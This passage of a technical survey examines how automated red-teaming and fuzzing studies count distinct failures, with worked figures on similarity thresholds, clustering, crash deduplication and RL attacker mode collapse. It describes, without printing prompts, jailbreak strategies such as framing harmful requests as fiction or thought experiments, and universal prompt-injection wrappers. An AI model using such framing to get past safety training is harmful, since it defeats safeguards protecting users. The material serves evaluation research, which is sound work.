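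When failures are compared with a bank of known attacks, the count depends on what is in the bank. If the bank has one attack, at 0°, the failures at 30°, 45° and 60° are novel. If it also has an attack at 45°, none are. In the first case, the analyst also has to compare the novel failures with each other, since the one at 45° is a near-duplicate of those at 30° and 60°.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and calls 12 of them novel compared with known attacks. It gives no cut-off for "novel", so another team could not tell whether the vulnerabilities it found would qualify.

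A threshold can also show how many items in a reference list a tool has matched. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that lists possible threats to a computer system. The paper compares these threats with ones written by experts and counts a similarity of at least 0.7 as high. Across 15 case studies, 1,594 outputs reached that level. Their average similarity was between 0.724 and 0.766, so a slightly stricter threshold would probably have removed a large share of them.

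### Thresholds in recent studies

Finding exact copies doesn't require a similarity threshold. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious "skills" (packages of instructions that an AI agent can load), distinguishes between identical files, files that differ only in details such as line breaks, and files with the same structural template. Removing identical files cut 852 records, or 10.1% of the core collection. Ignoring formatting differences merged only 23 more. Neither step can find reworded attacks, so researchers have to choose a similarity threshold to detect them.

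Thresholds vary widely. *JPRO* (2025), a study of attacks on models that accept images, counts attacks as unique if their similarity is below 0.6, which it says ensures "a certain semantic difference". The embeddings come from CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text. *JPRO* then measures how many attempts a method needs to find five unique attacks for one harmful request. Fixing the number of unique attacks avoids comparing sets of different sizes, but the result still depends on the threshold.

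The competition organisers' distance of 0.35 is a similarity of 0.65, and they acknowledge that their grouping is sensitive to both the cut-off and the embedding model. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* sets its cut-off for near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.95 and notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below it. Its near-duplicate shares rose to between 13% and 21% during training. These figures can't be compared directly, because a similarity of 0.9 may be rare with one embedding model and common with another.

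*CREDENCE* (2026) gives a better reason for its threshold, although the items it compares are factual claims extracted from text, not failures. It tested several values and chose 0.92. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the share of claims flagged as redundant stayed low and nearly flat. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised that share by 10 to 11 percentage points and merged claims that give different information about the same subject, such as the year a ruler was born and the year the reign began.

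That is good evidence against 0.80, but a flat region doesn't prove the grouping is right. Linking puts the five vectors into one group at any threshold from 0.5 to 0.96, whether they have one cause or five.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) reports its failure counts at three similarity thresholds. It compares activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, rather than text embeddings. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the count for its best method, CSG, from 11,659 to 12,638, and the count for the strongest older fuzzer from 5,910 to 6,590. The ranking of the tools did not change.

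This stability comes partly from the study's merging rule. The study merges two failures only if they have the same seed input and the same wrong output, so loosening the threshold can't merge failures from different seeds. If a tool found one weakness from 1,000 seeds, that weakness would count at least 1,000 times at any threshold.

### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

A threshold is easier to defend if it agrees with people's judgements about which failures are the same. The analyst draws a sample of pairs and asks people to label each pair "same" or "different", using a definition such as whether one repair would fix both failures. At least two people should label each pair, so that the analyst can see how far they agree. The analyst then calculates two figures for each possible threshold:

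- precision: of the pairs above the threshold, the share that people call the same
- recall: of the pairs that people call the same, the share above the threshold

Nearly all pairs drawn at random would contain two different failures, so it makes sense to draw some pairs from each range of similarity. Here is an invented example with 1,000 failures and 100 labelled pairs from each range.

| Similarity | Pairs in the whole set | "Same" out of 100 labelled | Estimated "same" pairs |
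|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 2,000 | 96 | 1,920 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 4,000 | 70 | 2,800 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 20,000 | 15 | 3,000 |
| below 0.80 | 473,500 | 1 | 4,735 |

A threshold of 0.95 has a precision of 96% but a recall of only 15%. At 0.90, precision is 79% and recall is 38%. At 0.80, precision falls to 30% and recall rises to 62%. No threshold has both high precision and high recall, and the best choice depends on the counting method. Linking needs very high precision, because one false link can merge two large groups.

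Recall has to be calculated from the last column. Of the 182 labelled pairs that people called the same, 166 have a similarity above 0.90, so the labelled pairs alone would give a recall of 91% instead of 38%. The difference comes from the bottom row, where a single labelled pair stands for an estimated 4,735 pairs in the whole set. One pair is very little evidence for that estimate, so the analyst would have to label many more pairs from that range to get a reliable recall.

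The analyst should check the chosen threshold on pairs that weren't used to choose it, and repeat the exercise after changing the embedding model or its input text. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* used 500 annotated prompt-response pairs to set the thresholds at which its detector classifies a response as a failure. Those labels don't show whether two failures are the same.

### Counting without a threshold

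*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids thresholds by giving partial credit to similar attacks. It describes each jailbreak as a set of building blocks and removes the blocks that all the jailbreaks share. The similarity ρ of two jailbreaks is the number of remaining blocks they have in common, divided by the number that occur in either. If w is the weight of each jailbreak, the effective number is

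N_eff = (Σ w_u)² / Σ w_u w_v ρ_uv, where the second sum is over all pairs u and v, including each jailbreak with itself

Ten equally weighted jailbreaks in two sets of five identical ones have an effective number of 100/50 = 2. The same formula gives 1.15 for the cosine similarities of the five vectors. This number would change only slightly if the vectors moved slightly, whereas the count from linking jumps from one to five when the threshold rises from 0.96 to 0.97.

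However, when all the weights are equal, N_eff is 1 divided by the average similarity, so it has the same weakness as mean pairwise distance. The grouped set from the previous section has many copies and the even set has none, but both have an effective number of 2.

### How ProbeLLM finds failure modes

ProbeLLM (Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses HDBSCAN to count failure modes. It starts from five public benchmarks, which include exam questions and short programming tasks. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiment, then writes new questions in two ways. A broad search looks for untried topics, and a local search makes small changes to earlier questions, such as replacing a name. ProbeLLM tests each of the 12 target models on 500 new questions, 100 per benchmark.

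When a target model gives a wrong answer, GPT-5.2 compares it with the verified correct answer and describes the error. ProbeLLM embeds the question together with this description, and HDBSCAN groups the embeddings. A language model then writes a description of each cluster's failure mode, based on a few typical failures, failures from the edge of the cluster, and similar questions that the target answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help keep the description from being too broad.

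The table compares ProbeLLM's clusters with those from the original benchmark questions for four target models. The number of failures is calculated from the published error rates, and the number of failures in clusters is the number of clusters times their average size.

| Target model | ProbeLLM: failures | In clusters | Clusters | Benchmarks: failures in clusters | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
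| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 108 | 10 | 121 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 149 | 11 | 228 | 2 |
| Ministral-14B | 325 | 191 | 18 | 150 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | 239 | 19 | 241 | 4 |

ProbeLLM found between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many clusters as the benchmarks did. The benchmarks had a larger number of clustered failures for three of the four models, so the number of failures doesn't explain the difference. The local search might explain some of it, because several versions of one question form the kind of small, dense group that HDBSCAN identifies as a cluster. Some clusters may therefore reflect a question that ProbeLLM varied many times rather than a separate failure mode.

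Huang and colleagues also clustered equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks together. Only a small fraction of the clusters contained failures from both sources. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds many failure modes that the benchmarks miss, although differences in style between generated and benchmark questions could also explain the separate clusters.

### How reliable are ProbeLLM's clusters?

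HDBSCAN labelled between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found as noise in the five models for which the paper gives a figure. The rate was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its 11 clusters cover only about half of its failures. The rest could be one-off mistakes or failure modes with too few examples to form a cluster.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM had a noise rate of 37%, compared with 61% and 77% for two older methods. Huang and colleagues interpret a low noise rate as a sign of cleaner discoveries. But a tool can also lower its noise rate by producing enough rewordings of an isolated failure to form a cluster.

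To test stability, Huang and colleagues varied the minimum cluster size from 3 to 15 and the number of neighbours from 1 to 9. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they calculated the fraction of settings in which the pair stayed together. The average ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models tested. They describe the failure modes as largely stable, but at 0.55 the average pair was apart in almost half of the settings.

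The test also measures whether pairs stay together, so it can miss a change in the number of clusters. If two clusters merged, every pair within them would stay together, but the count would fall by one. The average cluster sizes in the table range from 10.6 to 13.6, which would be impossible with a minimum size of 15, so the clusters must have changed at that setting.

Five annotators with computer science backgrounds checked the results. They judged 94% of the questions answerable and 94% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with all of the automatic judge's verdicts that they checked. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the descriptions of failure modes average scores of 4.3 for faithfulness, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness.

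The annotators also looked at sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and tried to find the odd one out. They succeeded 93% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the failures in a cluster have something in common, but it doesn't rule out that several clusters contain the same failure mode. If one cluster contained clock errors about trains and another contained clock errors about hospital shifts, annotators would easily spot a hospital question among train questions, but the count would be one too high because it included the same failure mode twice.

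### Does the number of clusters measure diversity?

Across the 12 target models, the number of clusters correlated with the average error rate at 0.864. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with more errors tend to have more diverse failures, and that the cluster count reflects this diversity rather than an artefact of the method.

The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because the models that failed more also had more failures to cluster. Every model had 500 simulations, so its number of failures is 500 times its error rate, and 0.864 is also the correlation between the number of clusters and the number of failures. Huang and colleagues equalised the set sizes for the comparison with benchmarks, but not for this correlation.

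A minimum cluster size is enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose two models have the same failure modes in the same proportions, but one fails 200 times and the other 400 times. A failure mode that accounts for 2% of failures would appear 4 times in the first model and 8 times in the second. With a minimum size of 6, it could form a cluster only for the second model.

The four models in the table fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 9.3 clusters per 100 clustered failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 7.4, Ministral-14B had 9.4 and Llama-3.1-8B had 7.9. The models that failed more often had more clusters in total, but not more clusters per failure.

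Other results in the paper show that the cluster count doesn't depend only on the number of failures. Mistral-7B v0.1, from 2023, and Ministral-3-8B, from 2025, both had 16 clusters, although their error rates were 81% and 57%. GPT-5.2 had 5 clusters at an error rate of 29% in one experiment and 10 clusters at 32% in another, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. Apparently, either the choice of question writer or chance variation between runs can double a model's count.

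A fairer comparison would use the subset method that Lee and colleagues applied to Self-BLEU. The model with the fewest failures in the main experiment had about 185, so one could draw 180 failures at random from each model, cluster them with the same settings, and average the number of clusters over many draws. If that average still rose with the error rate, it would be evidence that models that fail more also fail in more varied ways.

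## What has software fuzzing shown about counting the same bug many times?

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* that nine repairs to one program stopped almost all of 57,142 crashes that two fuzzers had labelled "unique". They could count the bugs behind these crashes because a crash in ordinary software has a cause in the code. After a developer repairs the cause, anyone can rerun the crashing inputs and see which still crash. Fuzzing research can therefore show how far a count of "distinct" failures may be from the number of causes. ProbeLLM's clusters cannot be checked this way because nobody knows the true number of failure modes.

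### The repair test

If a program reserves space for 100 characters and never checks the length of its input, almost any longer text can crash it. A fuzzer could collect thousands of these inputs, but one length check would prevent all the crashes. Klees and colleagues therefore define two crashing inputs as revealing the same bug if the same repair stops both from crashing the program.

The repair has to be minimal, because deleting an entire feature would stop every crash in it, and the test would count one bug where there might have been ten. People can also disagree about whether a change to the code is one repair or two, and Klees and colleagues admit that what makes a bug distinct is subjective. Still, their definition is based on the cause of a crash, while the usual shortcuts rely on its symptoms.

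### Execution paths and call stacks

A newly discovered bug has no repair yet, so researchers need another way to sort crashes. One common method uses the path the program took through its code. AFL, for years the standard fuzzer in research, records "edges", which are jumps from one block of code to the next. It labels a crash unique if the run used an edge that no earlier crash had used, or skipped an edge that all earlier crashes had.

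This rule can split one bug into many. If a program makes ten independent yes/no decisions and then always crashes at the same faulty line, AFL can report up to 11 unique crashes. The number depends on the order in which the crashes arrive, as in greedy filtering.

The other common method uses the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. If function A called B and B called C, the stack reads C, B, A from the top. The researcher takes the top entries, usually three to five, and turns them into a short code called a stack hash. If two crashes have the same hash, they count as one bug.

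Klees and colleagues show with a small example that this can go wrong in both directions. A function called *format* damages a piece of text and passes it to *prepare*, which passes it to *output*, where the program crashes. Two other functions, *f* and *g*, both call *format*.

| Stack entries in the hash | Entries compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | output, prepare | merges this bug with any other bug that damages the text before *prepare* |
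| 3 | output, prepare, format | correct: one bug |
| 5 | also includes *f* or *g* | splits the bug into two |

The number of entries works like a similarity threshold, and the right number for one bug can be wrong for another.

Some recent systems count bugs by where the program crashes. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a location in the code at which some input reliably triggers a crash. This makes every reported vulnerability easy to verify. But if two functions each damage the text and the program crashes in *output* both times, the definition gives one vulnerability, although a developer has to fix two functions.

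### Nine bugs in one program

Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018. Seven used AFL's coverage rule to separate crashes, and seven used stack hashes. Only six relied mainly on programs with known bugs, where the cause of each crash is certain. Eight others traced some crashes to their causes, often just as case studies.

To find out how much the shortcuts matter, the team ran AFL and a newer version, AFLFast, on *cxxfilt*, a small tool that makes the internal names in C++ programs readable. In the years since the tested version, developers had fixed most of its bugs. The team built 812 later versions and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on each. When an input stopped causing a crash, they attributed it to the bug that the new version had fixed.

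A memory error doesn't always crash a program, so an unrelated change can hide a bug without repairing it. The team therefore added sanitizers, which report memory errors even when the program keeps running. They also read every change that had stopped a crash to make sure it repaired only one bug, and split one large change into five.

| Bug | "Unique" crashes | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other bugs |
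|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

About 100 further crashes either persisted in the newest version or stopped for reasons the team couldn't explain. The team calculated that AFL's rule overcounted the bugs 6,339-fold and stack hashes 66-fold.

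The first of these figures makes AFL look somewhat worse than it is, because it pools many separate runs and AFL only removes repeats within a run. The median 24-hour run starting from an empty file produced about 540 unique crashes with AFL and 1,400 with AFLFast. Each run found between three and eight of the bugs, so even a typical single run had at least 67 "unique" crashes per bug.

Three of the nine bugs account for 98% of the crashes, and every run found all three. The other six are much rarer, and no run found all of them.

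Stack hashing reported far too many bugs overall, but it could also miss a real one, because about 16% of all hashes belonged to more than one bug. Bug G, for example, caused only two crashes, and both had hashes that also appeared in crashes from other bugs. A researcher who kept one crash per hash could have discarded both and missed the bug.

The choice of count also changed the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast's lead in unique crashes was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but its lead in bugs was small and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

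These results all come from a single program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs would show the same pattern. But they cite a separate study by van Tonder and colleagues, which compared both shortcuts with repairs in different programs and also found that the shortcuts tended to overcount.

### Did researchers change how they count?

Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published since 2018. Most (71%) now compared fuzzers by the bugs they found or rediscovered, but 63% used no statistical test. The team also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers. One described MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that use up a program's memory. MemLock found significantly more unique crashes than AFL on three programs, but when the team traced the crashes to their causes, AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

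MemLock favours inputs that lead to deeper chains of function calls. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that this inflated its count of unique crashes, since the same bug reached at different depths can be counted several times. A tool can thus score well simply because it looks for the kind of variation that raises the count.

Counting CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, can also count the same bug more than once. Researchers can request a CVE for each bug they report. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, some because they duplicated other entries, and the details of the remaining 26% were not yet public. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to the same bug, which the program's maintainers had never acknowledged.

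### AI agents in the Windows kernel

AI agents, like fuzzers, can now find bugs in bulk. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, asked AI agents to search 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had a debugger and a disassembler, which translates compiled programs into a more readable form, but no source code or hints about where the bugs were. Seven language models each used three million output tokens on every component. For each bug it claimed, an agent had to submit a program that crashes Windows and a written analysis of the cause.

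The benchmark then processed each report in three steps:

1. It ran the crashing program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. At least one run had to reproduce the crash.
2. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, compared the agent's analysis with the crash records and with the same agent's earlier reports on that component. It marked a report as a duplicate if one minimal fix would block both crashes.
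3. Human reviewers checked the results and corrected 10 verdicts.

The judge applies the repair test without an actual repair, so it has to infer what a fix would do. Of 334 reports, 248 were unique findings, 28 were valid duplicates and 58 failed. Nearly all the failures were mechanical: 12 reports lacked a required file, 21 contained programs that did not build, and 24 produced no verified crash.

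Only about 10% of the valid reports were duplicates, a much lower share than for *cxxfilt*, but the agents had already done much of the sorting. They were told to find unique crashes, and they chose what to report. GPT-6 Sol, the most successful of the seven models, caused 431 kernel crashes during its searches but submitted only 138 reports, of which 116 were unique findings.

The number of reports can also hide the point at which a search is finding little that is new. In three successive stages of a million tokens per component, Grok 4.7 submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports, which contained 18, 6 and 1 unique findings.

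The 248 findings include duplicates, because a bug found by two models counts twice. Kim and colleagues merged findings across models only for the 110 that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later, and those came from 70 bugs. If the rest overlapped to the same extent, the 248 findings would represent about 160 bugs.

Kim and colleagues gave the judge 48 reports about ten bugs that Microsoft had already patched. Sorting the reports by call stack split the ten bugs into 20 groups, whereas the judge recognised every report as a duplicate. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't split bugs the way call stacks do. However, the test included no pairs of different bugs with similar crashes, so a judge that merged bugs far too readily could have done just as well.

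The human review better shows how often the judge merged wrongly. Reviewers reversed none of the judge's 27 merges in the main experiment, but 7 of 70 in a second experiment that compared disassemblers. They also added eight merges the judge had missed across the two experiments.

### Does code coverage predict the number of bugs?

Code coverage doesn't require any crashes, so it avoids the problem of sorting them. It measures how many of a program's lines, branches or edges the tests have run, and 77% of the papers in Schloegel's review report it. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs, so coverage must have some connection with finding bugs.

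Much of that connection may come from the number of tests. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied collections of tests for ordinary software. They found a moderate to high correlation between a collection's coverage and its ability to detect faults, but the correlation was usually low to moderate among collections of the same size (quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021). Larger collections run more code and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection rise together even if coverage itself adds little.

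Studies of fuzzers differ on how closely code coverage tracks the number of bugs found. In *UNIFUZZ* (2020), most of the rank correlations between line coverage and unique bugs were below 0.60, and the fuzzer with the highest coverage of one program did not find the most bugs in it. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found, but only moderate agreement between the two measures on which fuzzer was best.

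Those two findings are compatible. Suppose fuzzer A covers 10,000 branches and finds 2 bugs after an hour, and covers 20,000 branches and finds 6 bugs after a day. Fuzzer B covers 9,000 branches and finds 3 bugs after an hour, and covers 19,000 branches and finds 8 bugs after a day. Across the four measurements, the correlation between coverage and bugs is 0.91. Yet A covers more branches at both times, while B finds more bugs. Coverage is useful here for judging whether a fuzzer is making progress, but not for judging which fuzzer finds more bugs.

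Some of the disagreement may come from the bug counts. If each run finds only three to eight bugs, as on *cxxfilt*, one lucky find can change the ranking, and a second bug-based comparison might give a different result. Klees and colleagues recommend bugs as the main measure and coverage as a secondary one, which seems reasonable with enough runs to average out chance.

*Fuzzing* (2022) found that coverage rankings change significantly with the properties of the benchmark. AFL, for example, ranked higher when the starting inputs already covered more of the program. Two fuzzers can also reach the same number of edges with almost none in common, as *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) points out, so equal totals don't mean one fuzzer can replace the other.

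The way researchers measure coverage can favour one fuzzer over another. Schloegel and colleagues found that the fuzzer FishFuzz appeared to cover 8.44% more edges than a rival when they measured both with FishFuzz's version of the test program. With a standard version, the lead shrank to 1.69%. FishFuzz's version included extra checking code, and only FishFuzz had saved inputs for reaching new parts of that code. A red-teaming tool that uses an embedding model to choose its attacks could gain a similar advantage if the same model later scores their diversity.

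Kim and colleagues provide a comparable figure for AI agents, although they measured the functions an agent inspected, not the ones it ran. Across the 84 searches, the number of unique bugs found had a rank correlation of −0.04 with functions inspected and 0.29 with the number of experiments on the virtual machine.

The near-zero figure partly reflects the mixture of components, which range from about 1,100 to 35,000 functions. Three components that read disk images produced 75% of the findings, so an agent could inspect many functions elsewhere and find little. But other results suggest that agents often inspect faulty code without noticing the fault. GLM 5.3 inspected 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a bug, but reported bugs in only 13. Claude Opus 5 inspected 90 and reported bugs in 52.

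### When there is no line of code to repair

The sizes of these errors depend on the programs and tools involved, so there is no reason to expect a language model's failures to be overcounted 66-fold. But embeddings can cause the same kind of error, because an embedding describes how a text reads, much as a stack hash describes where a program crashed, and neither identifies what caused the failure.

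The repair test is harder to apply to language models. A model's answer of "25:40" comes from billions of numerical weights rather than a faulty line of code, and a developer can change the model's behaviour by retraining it, rewriting its instructions, filtering its inputs or giving it an external tool. Developers can still ask whether one repair removes both failures, but the answer depends on which repair they choose. Code coverage has no direct equivalent in the weights either, although researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate.

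The assistant made two clock errors ("25:40" and "29:00") and one percentage error ("10 euros"). An instruction to restart the clock at midnight might fix the first two answers but not the third, which would make two failure modes. A calculator that handles both times and percentages might fix all three, which would make one. A filter that blocks one exact question would fix only that question, so every rewording would count as a new failure mode.

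A team that wants a count therefore has to specify what kind of repair it means and how narrow the repair must be. For instance, it could accept a repair only if the model's answers to a fixed set of ordinary questions stay the same. Without such a condition, making the model refuse every request would count as a single repair for all its harmful answers, and they would all appear to share a cause.

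A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a failure can disappear by chance. If an attack works half the time, a single retry after a useless repair has a 50% chance of failing, which would make the repair look successful. With five independent retries, the chance that all fail is about 3%. Software has a milder form of this problem. In the Windows benchmark, 62 of the 248 unique findings crashed in only one to three of their four replays. Retraining also tends to change answers that have nothing to do with the intended repair, so a team should check which failures disappear after retraining on unrelated material.

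A failure can also stop without anyone repairing its cause. Of the most serious Windows findings, 54 no longer crashed the newer version. Microsoft had repaired the bug in 48 cases, but in the other six an update had blocked the crashing program at another point on its path. A new safety filter could similarly stop an attack on a chatbot without fixing the underlying weakness. The test should therefore include new rewordings of each attack, since a filter may catch the original wording and miss the others.

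Applying and testing many repairs takes a lot of work, so a team may prefer to have a language model judge whether one repair would stop both failures, as Kim and colleagues did. Their judge could compare each explanation with the records of replayed crashes. A judge of chatbot failures would have much less evidence, because a transcript shows the model's output but not which part of its computation went wrong.

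## Why do automated attackers repeat themselves, and what does it do to their results?

Attacker models that learn from their own successes tend to settle on a few kinds of attack that reliably succeed, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava trained the same attacker three times. At the start, its first attack succeeded on at most 4% of the test requests. By the end, it succeeded on 58% to 85%, but the attacks it wrote for any one request had become 37% to 39% less varied. Mode collapse inflates raw counts of successful attacks because more and more of the new successes are repeats.

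### Why a reward for success favours one strategy

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by trial and error. The attacker writes an attack, a judge (usually another model) decides whether it worked, and the training makes successful attacks more likely in future. Suppose the attacker uses strategy k for a share p_k of its attacks and succeeds with it at a rate s_k. Then

expected success rate = Σ p_k s_k

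An attacker's overall success rate is a weighted average of the success rates of its strategies, so no mix can beat using the best one every time. If one strategy works 60% of the time and another works 40% of the time, using them equally gives a success rate of 50%, and using only the stronger one gives 60%. The attacker therefore learns to drop the weaker strategy, even though it exposes a real weakness. If both strategies work equally well, every mix gets the same reward. A few lucky successes can then shift the attacker towards one of them, and the reward does not correct the shift.

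Training can quickly shift an attacker toward its most successful strategy. Suppose an attacker starts with an equal split between two strategies, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. If each round of training multiplies a strategy's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, the stronger strategy would account for 88% of attacks after five rounds and 98% after ten.

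Many recent attackers use a method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and each attack i gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

In the simplest version, the reward r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

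Suppose six of eight attacks succeed, five of them rewordings of one trick and the sixth a new trick. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58. The new trick gets no extra reward for being new, and the repeated one gets five times as much reinforcement in total. If only one attack in the group succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so whichever strategy works first can become much more likely than the others. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group, even if it wrote the same attack eight times.

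Many methods also penalise the attacker for moving away from the model it started as, which can preserve some variety. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's output probabilities have shifted. With a simple reward for success, the ideal attacker would write attack x with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(s(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing x and s(x) is the chance that x succeeds. If the original model used the 60% and 40% strategies equally often, the ideal attacker would use them in a ratio of exp(0.2/β) to 1. That is about 7 to 1 for β = 0.1, the weight that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used for their attacker. With Tava's β of 0.005, the ratio is e⁴⁰ to 1, so the weaker strategy would practically disappear. GRPO rescales the rewards,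 so these ratios only indicate the direction of the effect.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, removed the penalty because it slowed training and limited the success rate. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, writes prompt injections and succeeded on 98 of 100 test tasks against GPT-4o. But they note that their attackers often converge on a universal strategy, such as placing the same sentences before and after every malicious instruction. Anyone could then paste in those sentences without the attacker model. If the GPT-4o attacker worked this way, its 98 successes would all come from one strategy.

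The trade-off between success and variety has existed since automated red teaming began. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of getting a language model to write questions that provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. The attacker they trained by reinforcement learning was the most successful but wrote the least diverse questions.

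### How much variety does an attacker lose?

Tava set out to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft. Bullwinkel's team had trained an attacker against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps and then sampled eight attacks for each harmful request. Almost all the attacks they inspected presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel and differed only in phrasing.

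That study gives no diversity figures for the attacker before training, so it doesn't show how much variety the training removed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also rewarded the attacker partly for following the strategy in its instructions and did not try training with several sets of instructions, so some of the narrowness may come from the instructions rather than from the reward for success.

Tava avoided both problems. The attacker's instructions mentioned no strategies, its only reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and Tava compared its attacks with those of the untrained model. Each run had 12 rounds, with the following steps:

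1. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender, Phi-4-mini, answered them.
2. A classifier judged the answers, and GRPO updated the attacker.
3. The updated attacker wrote a new set of attacks and went through a second update.
4. The defender trained to refuse up to 64 of the successful attacks while still answering harmless questions.

After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it hadn't trained on. Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between the attacks on request b after update u. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is

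ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over the requests and update 0 is the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the variety has gone. Before the experiment, Tava decided to report a reduction only if ADR and its entire 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker had also become clearly more successful.

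The table shows the checks after rounds 4, 8 and 12. ASR is the share of the 26 requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender, so changes in the defender don't affect it.

| Round | Run 1: ADR | ASR | Run 2: ADR | ASR | Run 3: ADR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 4% | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 42% | 0.84 | 4% | 0.79 | 35% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 92% | 0.77 | 38% | 0.79 | 58% |
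| 12 | 0.63 | 85% | 0.61 | 58% | 0.63 | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In two runs, the attacks became more varied at first, with ADR reaching 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second update in run 2. Someone running a much shorter experiment might therefore have concluded that training increases diversity.

At Tava's threshold of 0.95, the share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% before training to 13–21%, so a filter with that threshold would still have kept most of the attacks.

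The number of successful attacks grew much faster, from 541 in the first three rounds of attack-writing to 5,616 in the last three, totaled across the three runs. Tava sorted these into seven families of strategy. The share using hypothetical framing, such as a story or a thought experiment, rose from 14% to 63%, while the share asking for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%.

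About two-thirds of the additional successes used hypothetical framing, but successes from the other six families combined also rose, from about 460 to about 2,070. The attackers became better at several strategies while relying more and more on hypothetical framing.

The three runs ended with almost the same ADR but very different mixes of strategies. After the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in run 1, 63% in run 2 and only 32% in run 3, where three other families had between 17% and 30% each. This may be because ADR compares only attacks on the same request. An attacker that used one strategy for fraud and another for weapons would have a low ADR even though it used several strategies overall. The family shares are approximate, because Tava assigned each attack to the family whose description had the most similar embedding, and nobody checked the labels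 by hand.

Tava stopped training after update 22, partly because of budget and partly because the confidence intervals of all three runs had fallen below 0.75. Diversity fluctuates (in run 1, ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18), so stopping when it happens to be low can exaggerate the decline. Tava acknowledges that the intervals may be too optimistic for this reason. The attacks had also become longer, which may explain part of the fall in embedding distance. Still, the much larger sets of training attacks lost a similar share of their variety, between 31% and 34%, so the timing is unlikely to have created the whole effect.

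The experiment doesn't show that narrowing made the attacker more successful. ADR and ASR were strongly negatively correlated (between −0.84 and −0.91), but ADR was about equally correlated with the number of updates, so both could simply have changed as training went on. Tava also didn't run a comparison with a fixed defender. However, the attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues inspected faced a fixed defender and were also narrow, so mode collapse probably doesn't require training the attacker and defender together.

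### Rewards for novelty

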